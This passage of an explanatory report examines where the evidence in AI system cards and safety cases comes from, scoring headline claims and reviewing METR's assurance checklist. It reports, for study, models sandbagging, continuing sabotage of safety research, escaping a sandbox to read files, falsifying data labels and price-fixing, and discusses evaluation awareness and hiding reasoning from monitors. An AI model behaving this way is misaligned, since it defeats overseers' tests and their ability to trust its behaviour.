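# Where the evidence in AI safety cases and evaluation reports comes from, and how much weight it deserves

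## What does it mean to ask where a safety claim comes from?

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions they have taken. One page of evidence may include a test result from a government laboratory, an excerpt from the model's reasoning, a score from another AI model, and the company's own statement about how it trained the model. The provenance of a piece of evidence is the record of who or what produced it, by what method, on which version of the model, and who reported it. Provenance matters because outsiders can rarely rerun the tests themselves.

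### The documents and their readers

The model card is the oldest of the formats. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short standard form for describing a model's intended uses, limitations and test results, to be completed by the model's maker. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) still uses that proposal as the baseline for comparing what large developers publish. Developers later expanded the form into the system card, which, according to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), also covers the wider deployed system around the model. The developer writes the card and publishes it with the model. Customers, researchers, journalists and officials rely on it, often because they have little else. These cards have become long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages.

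An evaluation report is narrower. It describes the method and results of a set of tests, and whoever ran the tests writes it. That may be the developer's own staff, a contractor, a nonprofit or a government body. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that success rates on the institute's tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute writes for governments and the public as well as for industry.

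A risk report is a developer's argued assessment of the combined risk from its models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. It also publishes a system card with each new model, explaining how that model changes the assessment. Anthropic's own experts draft the risk report. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy approve it, then send it to the board and to a trust that helps oversee the company.

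*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Typically the developer writes it ahead of a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use this process. A safety case is stricter than a system card, in which a developer can list findings without drawing an overall conclusion. In a safety case, the developer has to start from the presumption that the system is unsafe and argue that it is safe enough. Critics in older industries have objected that the format can give false assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review.

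### From claim to evidence

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues reduce a safety case to a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. Safety engineers have diagram notations for this, but a few sentences of prose are enough. An imaginary model, M, can serve as an example.

The claim is that releasing M to the public does not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. The argument is that M cannot give a novice real help with the difficult steps, even with its safeguards off, so a malicious novice with M is about as dangerous as one without it. Researchers call this an inability argument. The evidence is an evaluation report in which M failed most of 500 laboratory-planning tasks.

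Its weak point is the step from the evidence to the argument. Low scores show inability only if M was trying. A model that strategically underperformed on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, would get the same low scores, and the risk would be unchanged. The developer therefore also needs to claim that M did not sandbag. This claim is load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion changes if it fails. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* gives much the same reason for studying the problem, which is that sandbagging could lead to wrong safety assessments and policy decisions.

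### Four kinds of evidence about one property

The sentences in the right-hand column are invented examples of what a developer might print to support the claim that M does not sandbag.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External observation | A result that a party outside the developer obtained by its own test or inspection | "The institute ran 400 biology questions twice, once after telling M that a high score would delay its release, and found no difference in accuracy." |
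| Model self-report | What the evaluated model says about itself, including its written reasoning when someone reads that as an account of its motives | "Before answering, M wrote that it should do its best on this task." |
| Second-model inference | A judgment about the evaluated model that another model makes as grader, monitor or auditor | "A grader model read 1,000 of M's transcripts and marked three as probable sandbagging." |
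| Developer assertion | A statement by the developer that the reader cannot check from the evidence shown | "We saw no sign of sandbagging during M's development." |

Self-report includes a model's answers to direct questions, and it can also include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that current models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to produce a long chain of thought. This text counts as self-report when someone reads it to learn why the model did what it did, because they are then treating it as testimony. Someone who only counts the steps in it is measuring an output.

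Whether a developer's claim counts as an assertion depends on what the reader can check, so the category is larger than it looks. Anthropic states that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. For the reader, a number from such a test is still close to an assertion unless the company also releases enough of the prompts, transcripts and scoring rules for an outsider to check the work.

Real documents mix these kinds of evidence. For Opus 5, Anthropic checked for sandbagging by sampling 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: 500 on chemical and biological weapons, 200 on cyberattacks and 150 on automating AI research. A grader model scored each transcript for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness, and 18 scored above the lowest point on a ten-point scale. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to get more points from the scoring system but declined to use it, describing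 it as a "hack", as "gaming" the test, or as beside the point of the task. The other two both involved DNA-synthesis screening. In one, a task about evading the screening, the model identified some limitations and possible fixes but treated them as out of scope and left them out of its answer. In the other, it delivered something different from what it had just described. Anthropic concluded that it "generally did not see any signs of sandbagging" that would have affected the results.

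The grader's scores are second-model inference. The reasons Opus 5 gave for knowingly scoring lower than it could are self-report. They matter because a model that does this appears to be underperforming, and only the stated motive makes those 16 cases look like honesty. Anthropic's conclusion is a developer assertion, because the reader does not have the transcripts. No part of the check is external observation. A careful record of provenance would also note that the transcripts came from three versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

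### Who produced it, who interpreted it, who reported it

The four labels are convenient, but each combines the answers to three separate questions: who or what produced the observation, who decided what it meant, and who reported it to the reader. For the sandbagging check, versions of Opus 5 produced the transcripts, a grader model and then Anthropic's staff interpreted them, and Anthropic reported the outcome.

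The answers differ most clearly when a developer publishes someone else's findings. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute a pre-release version of Opus 5 for open-ended testing at the institute's discretion, and reproduced the institute's write-up word for word in the system card. In one test, the institute started the model partway through a task in which an AI agent was already undermining safety research, to see whether the model would continue. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos 5. The institute produced and interpreted the observation, and Anthropic reported it.

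Calling this "external" is right but incomplete, because Anthropic decided to grant access and to print the result. The institute also used methods for making its scenarios more realistic that grew out of joint research with Anthropic. However, the verbatim text includes the institute's warning that its results have "substantial limitations", which a developer's paraphrase might have omitted.

The main limitation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute explains, in an account of another experiment, that an agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs in the institute's main, unprompted evaluation. But when the institute asked it directly to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions, it was right 95% of the time. So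 a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it has not noticed one. OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons openly about how someone will grade or monitor it, readers can treat the test much like one the model saw during training.

Other developer documents include less of the outside party's own account. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that testing of Mythos 5 by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, "was consistent with this conclusion", meaning Anthropic's own conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research. METR made the observation, but that sentence gives the reader only Anthropic's interpretation of it. In September Anthropic wrote that a testing partner had watched a newer model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. A reader could fully accept the partner's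 observation and still dispute that rating.

Who reports a result can also affect which finding comes first. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists the UK AI Security Institute's main results, including that the model attacked simulated open-source projects outside the scope of its task. The institute opened its own post, published on 28 September 2026, with the finding that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The list in OpenAI's card doesn't include that comparison, so someone who read only the card came away with a different idea of the main finding. This isn't evidence that OpenAI held anything back, because the institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out.

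### Source and quality are different things

Knowing where a piece of evidence comes from doesn't settle whether it is any good. An outside test can be weak, and sometimes the testers say so themselves. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. It found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for the previous model. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at a higher one. OpenAI reports that, given so much awareness and so little time, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

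Readers can't tell from the form of a developer's statement whether it is true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic later corrected this in the changelog, explaining that the training data had mixed the public training and test sets, but that the published scores came from a separate set it had not trained on. No reader could have caught the error from the card. The correction is also a developer's assertion, though there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

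Published schemes for grading evidence tend to measure something other than provenance, or only part of it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence by method into seven categories, such as empirical, expert-derived and formal, so a stress test by the developer's staff and one by a government laboratory both count as empirical. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents involving AI agents, does grade by source. It gives its highest grade to attributable primary evidence, even from a party to the incident, so a company's account of its own accident ranks at the top. This is a sensible way to grade how close a source was to the event, but it does not measure the source's candour or competence.

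Rejecting a claim only because of who made it is the genetic fallacy, and in this field it also throws away evidence. Only the developer knows what went into the training data or what its internal monitors caught, so a reader who ignores developers loses those facts. A reader who ignores self-report loses the one clue to why Opus 5 passed up those points. The sensible response to a doubtful source is to ask how much more likely the source would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false (the likelihood ratio), and what else could confirm the statement. As *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues, knowing where a machine's self-report came from can show that the report needs grounding, but showing that it has any requires intervening on the system's internals.

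The source of a safety claim matters mainly because readers mostly cannot repeat the tests on frontier models. The developer keeps the model's weights, the versions without safeguards and most of the transcripts private, sometimes for good reasons of public safety. Readers therefore have to rely on the skill, access and incentives of whoever did the work. Anthropic's policy defines a risk report as "significantly redacted" if its public readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The policy requires an outside review of such a report when it covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. The first Anthropic risk report under the current version of the policy lists one appendix in its contents only as "[Appendix redacted]".

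Outside testers cannot test a model before its release unless the developer gives them access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before releasing it in September 2026, though the institute had tested Mythos 5.

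## What do published cards and reports reveal about their sources?

The model card template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 had fields for the organisation that built the model, the evaluation data and the metrics, but no separate field for who ran the tests. One was hardly necessary, because the developer filled in the card and readers could assume that it had also done the testing. Some cards are still close to that format. Google DeepMind describes the cards in its *Model cards* index as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation.

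The longest system cards now combine evidence from several sources. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic published a card of more than 300 pages for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without certain safeguards. It includes the results of Anthropic's own tests, along with findings from METR, the UK AI Security Institute, the consultancy Deloitte and the testing companies Gray Swan and Andon Labs. Other AI models scored many of the results.

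Publication has also been uneven. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a card, despite earlier promises to governments about transparency. When Fortune (2025) asked why, a spokesperson said that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" and that a card was "forthcoming". This is a developer assertion that identifies no test, tester or result. A week after Google first gave that answer, it had still not published a card. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Google replied that it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family", Fortune reported. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need such a report because it was "not a frontier model".

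Google's documents have since become more informative about their sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings for independent external safety testing in both its account of general methods and its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so readers can find the outside evidence from the contents page.

### Fourteen headline claims

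Many readers of a long card read only the summary, so it matters whether sources are visible there. The table below classifies fourteen claims from the summaries of two 2026 cards. Seven are the lead claims of the seven numbered points in OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The other seven come from Anthropic's executive summary for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They are the three risk determinations in the first paragraph and the main claim of each of the next four paragraphs. The sample leaves out Anthropic's paragraphs on model welfare and general capabilities.

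Each claim's label depends only on the evidence given in the summary. If the summary mentions any outside test, the claim counts as external observation, even if most of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. This rule favors developers. If the summary mentions no source, or only unspecified tests by the developer, the claim counts as developer assertion.

| Developer | Claim | Evidence offered in the summary | Label |
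|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The risk from misalignment is very low | "Our overall assessment" | Developer assertion |
| Anthropic | The model is well below the company's engineers at AI research | Capability trend; testing by METR | External observation |
| Anthropic | The model does not cross the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons | The company's judgment, "much less clear" than for earlier models | Developer assertion |
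| Anthropic | Breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult | Internal and external attack testing; no outside party named | External observation |
| Anthropic | The model handles harmful requests about as well as its predecessors | Unspecified tests | Developer assertion |
| Anthropic | As an agent, it is about as vulnerable to attack as recent models | A Gray Swan benchmark; other tests | External observation |
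| Anthropic | Its behaviour is about as well aligned as that of Opus 4.8 | "Tests of its behavior" | Developer assertion |
| OpenAI | Astra reaches the Critical level of cyber capability | None | Developer assertion |
| OpenAI | Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors | Offline tests; internal and external testing; no outside party named | External observation |
| OpenAI | Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many flags in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks | Second-model inference |
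| OpenAI | Misalignment monitoring covers all external tool use | None | Developer assertion |
| OpenAI | Astra is harder to monitor than Sol | Tests against OpenAI's own monitors | Second-model inference |
| OpenAI | Astra acts more responsibly in browsers and workplaces | Unspecified tests | Developer assertion |
| OpenAI | Astra is safer in higher-risk scenarios | Requests from real use and from human attackers; grader not named | Developer assertion |

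Eight of the fourteen claims are developer assertions, four are external observations and two are second-model inferences. One of the second-model labels is uncertain. OpenAI does not explain in its overview what raised the flags in the coding simulation, but with 54,000 tasks it was almost certainly an automated monitor. None of the claims relies on self-report, though OpenAI's point about monitoring, that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, is partly a warning about self-report.

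Only two of the four external observations name the outside party, and Anthropic reported both. OpenAI's overview names no outside tester, although the card later includes results from Apollo Research's and the UK institute's tests of Astra.

The count depends on how claims are labelled. If each claim were labelled by its main evidence, Anthropic's claim about AI research would probably count as an assertion, because METR's testing is cited only as confirmation. The sample is also small, at two summaries, and the summary is the part of a card with the least room for sources.

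Several of the assertions can be traced to evidence in the body of the cards. Anthropic's claim about aligned behaviour rests largely on an automated audit, in which investigator models carried out about 2,900 investigations of each model and scored them, so the evidence is mostly second-model inference. Anthropic makes this clearer in the launch post than in the executive summary, by attributing the finding to "our automated alignment assessment". The claim about novel weapons rests on a Deloitte panel, trials with human participants and outside expert graders. For the claim about browsers and workplaces, OpenAI reports tests run with Gray Swan and its own automated attacks, in which Astra's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

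The body of a card can also contain details about a source that change what a score means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes two tests of how the model handles hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. OpenAI discloses that both tests use some of the model's training data, so the scores do not show how the model would handle new kinds of attack. OpenAI also names GPT-4o as the grader of its bias test and GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor that read the model's reasoning.

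That monitor did markedly worse on two groups of tests than it had with an earlier model. OpenAI's staff read the misclassified cases and concluded that the monitor and a separate answer grader had often been judging different things, and that much of the decline might come from the tests rather than from the model. OpenAI then decided to leave both groups out of future cards until it has improved the tests. The reader learns who made each judgment, which is good practice, but only OpenAI's staff saw the cases, and they used their reading to discount an unfavourable result.

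### An outside reading of the Mythos 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public interface. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged Anthropic more open than either about comparisons with competitors and about contamination (test material leaking into the training data).

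Simula's more serious criticism is that the card reports declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example is testing by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Simula, the institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

The institute's text in the card gives a rate of 14% for Mythos 5, 2% for Claude Mythos Preview, and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The ratio of seven is therefore right for Mythos Preview, but the ratio for the Opus models is about fourteen. These rates come from a test that starts the model partway through an act of sabotage, the same kind of test the institute later ran on Opus 5. In the unprompted test, Mythos 5 did not compromise the research at all. Outside critics, like developers, can lose the context of a result. Simula's summary doesn't mention that the model started partway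 through sabotage. It also describes the behaviour as working against tests of the model's own conduct, when the institute was testing whether a model employed as a research agent would sabotage AI safety research.

Simula also writes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards have become worse at blocking prompt injection, but the results vary by test. On Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own browser test used newer attacks, and 6.5% of them succeeded against Mythos 5 with the safeguards then in use, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. In response, Anthropic developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in that test, and it planned to deploy them.

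In the executive summary, Anthropic describes the Gray Swan result as the best yet seen on that benchmark and omits the browser result, although the external Gray Swan result was the less informative of the two. Anthropic explains in the body that its models have scored at or near the maximum on the Gray Swan benchmark for several releases, and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

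Two of Simula's other criticisms need qualifying. Simula says that Anthropic quietly reported a decline in the handling of self-harm, but the executive summary mentions regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that a change to the instructions in Anthropic's app largely dealt with them. Simula also objects to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. That fits the safeguard on frontier AI development as Anthropic first released it. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic had changed it by 11 June to pass the request to an Opus model instead. The apps notify the user when this happens.

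### Which outside results reach the summary

The executive summary mentions neither the UK institute nor its finding about sabotage. In a list of key alignment findings, Anthropic credits the institute and writes that Mythos 5 more readily continues misaligned actions that someone else has written into its record. Anthropic gives no figures there and adds that it does not find the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous". The figures and caveats appear about thirty pages later, in the reproduced text of the institute's report, where the institute calls the increase "noteworthy".

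Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business in competition with other models, and reported a partial regression in alignment compared with Opus 4.8. In the head-to-head version, Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing, which it had itself described as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". That result is missing from both the list of key findings and the executive summary.

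Anthropic's executive summary names two outside testers, METR and Gray Swan, whose results supported the company's conclusions or looked good for the model. It omits two others whose results were unwelcome. This is not enough to show concealment, because the summary also discloses several unfavourable findings from Anthropic's own work, including reckless actions in pursuit of users' goals, signs that the model suspects it is being tested, and reasoning text that has become harder to read. The summary also omits a source that would have helped Anthropic. Its claim that Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models matches a comparison that the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK institute ran, with models from three companies as judges, but a reader of the summary alone would take the claim for Anthropic's own opinion.

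Anthropic tried to check whether the alignment section was fair by giving an earlier model, Mythos Preview, access to many internal Slack channels and asking it to compare a near-final draft with what staff were saying. The model replied that the draft presented the UK institute's findings "in full, including their most critical conclusions". That was accurate for the alignment section, the only section it reviewed. Anthropic published the reply without the model's accompanying list of concerns, but commented that the reply's tone was slightly warmer than the list seemed to merit.

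Summaries can also contain plain errors. Until 25 June, the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the section it summarised gave it as "very low". The mistake concerned the card's main conclusion about misalignment and made Anthropic look slightly worse.

### How many claims can a reader check?

Two studies at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to measure this across many documents. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, 20.1% as unsubstantiated and the other 41.8% as in between. Safety claims had the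 weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

These figures measure how well a document supports its claims, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. They also do not apply directly to the long system cards of the largest developers, because Hugging Face cards are often short and many describe small open models. The headline figure combines HELM reports, which come from an outside tester, with model cards, which usually come from the model's maker, so it cannot be used to compare how well the two kinds of source support their claims.

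The reported interval of 33.5% to 42.8% also looks too narrow. Treating all 412 claims as independent gives almost exactly the same range. But the claims came from only 92 documents, an average of four to five each, and claims from the same document are probably not independent, because a careful author tends to support most of them. Allowing for this would probably widen the interval. The reported interval also does not account for the possibility that another rater would have scored the same claims differently.

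Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* applied a stricter test, asking whether a reader could validate a claim using only the information released with it. It applied a six-field rubric to 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, and only 21% passed. Claims usually failed because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or readers lacked access to something the test required. With so few claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%, and Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. Still, both studies point in the same direction as the fourteen headline claims above.

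Neither study scores the source of a claim separately. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) comes closer, because it grades a claim's documentation separately from the confidence the claim deserves. The documentation score covers eight weighted categories, such as the threat model, the evidence of capability and the safeguards, each rated from 0 to 4. The confidence label is high only if the methods are public and outsiders have meaningfully challenged or replicated the work. It is low if the claim depends mainly on redacted or unspecified evidence, or on promises. A well-organised section about a secret test would therefore get a good documentation score and a low confidence label, which seems right. Samadi is the sole author and openly treats the weights as approximate, so the separation of documentation from confidence is more useful than the scores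 themselves.

### Evidence that does not support the conclusion

A developer can document its evidence well and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from it. Critics said this of the 2025 evaluation reports. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests and came close to the ceiling on the fourth, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was below its high-risk threshold. It did not explain what result would have crossed that threshold. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons without explaining what most of those thresholds meant. The critics also suspected that developers were not trying hard enough to bring out what their models could do. When other researchers reran one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the success rate rose from 5% to 100%.

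Researchers who had worked on the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 agreed that it fell short of a rigorous argument, but replied that it was an incomplete pilot and was never meant as a safety case. One of them thought that a version that relied much less on readers' trust would have to be a few times longer. Their answer is fair, but it also means that readers who treated the assessment as an argument for safety were relying on an argument its writers had not tried to make.

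The Mythos 5 card shows more clearly how evidence led to a decision. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether the model can substitute for scarce human expertise. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might cross the threshold.

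Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. The exercise could not settle the question, since it involved only six teams and a defensive task. The card reports both the outside graders' finding and Anthropic's conflicting interpretation, so a reader who thinks the exercise should have counted for more can argue that from the card itself.

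### What developers have to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, proposes a reporting standard that addresses many of these gaps for tests of chemical and biological capability. A developer that follows it describes how the test was built, which version of the model took it, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. The developer also reports who graded the answers and how, or, if a model graded them, which model it was and how it was checked. The report also describes the human baseline and what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Of the five instruments here, STREAM comes closest to requiring developers to state the source of each result, but it is voluntary and covers only one area of risk.

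Anthropic ran the expert attack exercises and human-participant trials in the Mythos 5 card on an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual refusals. In a footnote, Anthropic says it did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expects their dangerous capabilities to have been "broadly similar". The only basis for applying the trial results to the released model is therefore the developer's own assertion. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, though most readers will miss the footnote.

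The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to giving the EU's AI Office a model report. The report must describe how the developer ran and scored its evaluations and include random samples of inputs and outputs. It must also include any available reports from independent external evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or justify having used none. The Code therefore requires developers to identify outside evidence by document, but not claim by claim. The report is mainly for the AI Office, however. The public gets at most a summary, and the Code does not require that summary to say where the evidence came from.

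California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could probably meet the requirement on third-party involvement with a general paragraph about outside testing, without saying which conclusions the outside testers contributed to.

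SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Cooley (2026), a law firm, advises that companies now face a "dual misrepresentation risk" from such laws. A company may be liable under the AI statute for what it tells a regulator, and under securities, fraud or consumer-protection law if it tells investors or customers something different. SB 53's rule applies to the content of a claim whether or not the developer identifies its source. It might still encourage better sourcing, because a company that has recorded the basis for a statement can more easily show that the statement was reasonable.

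New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty requires a developer to identify who produced a test result.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits create a new outside source of evidence, which the other two state laws do not. But an audit covers a company once a year, while the claims in a system card concern a particular model at its release. A developer could pass its audit and still publish a card in which most of the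 headline claims are its own assertions.

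## How much can a developer's own statement support?

Eight of the fourteen headline claims in Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries were developer assertions. Better sourcing would lower that number, but outsiders can learn some facts about a model, such as how the company trained it, only from the developer. An outside tester can measure what the finished model does, but usually can't tell from its behaviour whether training gave it a reason to hide something.

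Developers have reasons to present facts about their own models favourably. A finding of high risk can delay a product or oblige the company to pay for stricter safeguards. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and notice evidence for what one already believes, also affects staff who don't intend to mislead anyone. People who have spent months making a model safe expect it to be safe, so they may check bad results more carefully than good ones.

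These pressures weaken a developer's statements without making them worthless, and some statements are stronger evidence than others. Almost any developer would say it takes safety seriously, whether or not it does, so that claim is almost no evidence. A statement that the company never penalised a model for the content of its reasoning is better evidence, because it is specific, some employees could contradict it, and knowingly lying about it could bring legal trouble in places such as California. An admission that damages the company is stronger still, because few companies would invent one.

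Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, listed real-time classifiers among the protections on the company's most capable models. These classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that they had not covered 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The February description was therefore incomplete when Anthropic published it, and the public could not have known.

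### METR's assurance checklist

METR has tried to make developers' statements more useful by choosing the questions. It first used its "assurance checklist" in its evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR spent three weeks on the evaluation and could read the model's reasoning in some tests. A monitor built on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

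METR acknowledged that a capable enough model could have faked these results, but thought this would have taken an unlikely jump in the model's abilities, its tools and access, or how far its reasoning could mislead a reader. OpenAI was best placed to know whether such a jump had happened, so METR asked it for background information. OpenAI's card pairs three of METR's assumptions with summarised examples of the answers.

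| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide relevant information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was not a large jump over existing models | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
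| METR's results were consistent with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2025) that these answers from the developer increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR's finding on GPT-5 therefore rests partly on the developer's assertions, though most readers would class it as external observation. This isn't a flaw in METR's work, because the alternative was to make the same assumptions without asking.

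METR used a fuller checklist later that year, when it reviewed Anthropic's first risk report on sabotage. Anthropic argued in that report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of harmful autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist, which has ten assumptions. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and explain briefly why. These are the main ones:

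- Anthropic did not train or modify the model in a way that would silently reduce its measured ability at autonomous work or AI research.
- The model has no surprising new abilities or features that METR does not know about.
- The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next, where it could reason unseen.
- Anthropic knows of no reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear, faithful or innocent. In particular, the model received no penalty for reasoning text about scheming, deception, sandbagging or similar behaviour.
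- Nobody saw the model sandbag at any point in training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR's access and information are good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic has seen internally.
- Anthropic has not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the most the model could do.

Several of these assumptions are about what the developer knows. A company can truthfully confirm that it knows of no problem even if it has never looked for one. The item on sandbagging is stronger than the others because it also requires monitoring that should have caught the behaviour.

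METR confirms that Anthropic completed the checklist, but the answers could not be published. Outside readers must therefore rely on METR's word that the answers exist and were good enough for METR's purposes.

METR also tried to check the answers against what employees believed, by asking to hold structured interviews with staff who had not seen their employer's responses. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one conversations. When METR published its review on 28 October 2025, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the checklist.

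One interview is very little evidence, but the method has promise because a company that wanted to mislead METR would have to keep many employees to the same story. It is less effective at catching honest mistakes, since an employee may share the company's mistaken belief or know nothing about the relevant part of training. METR had also asked Anthropic to let staff read the checklist answers internally, so that anyone who spotted an error could object. That is a sensible safeguard, but employees who have read the answers can no longer give an independent account in an interview.

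METR followed up on five topics: the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in training compute between models, training pressure on the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR still had to take some of the answers on Anthropic's word. For example, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in compute, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

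METR has continued to use questionnaires of this kind. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire it had developed for a pilot risk report (METR, 2026).

### The answer that changed

One of the five follow-ups changed Anthropic's report. In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its chain of thought but still have them.

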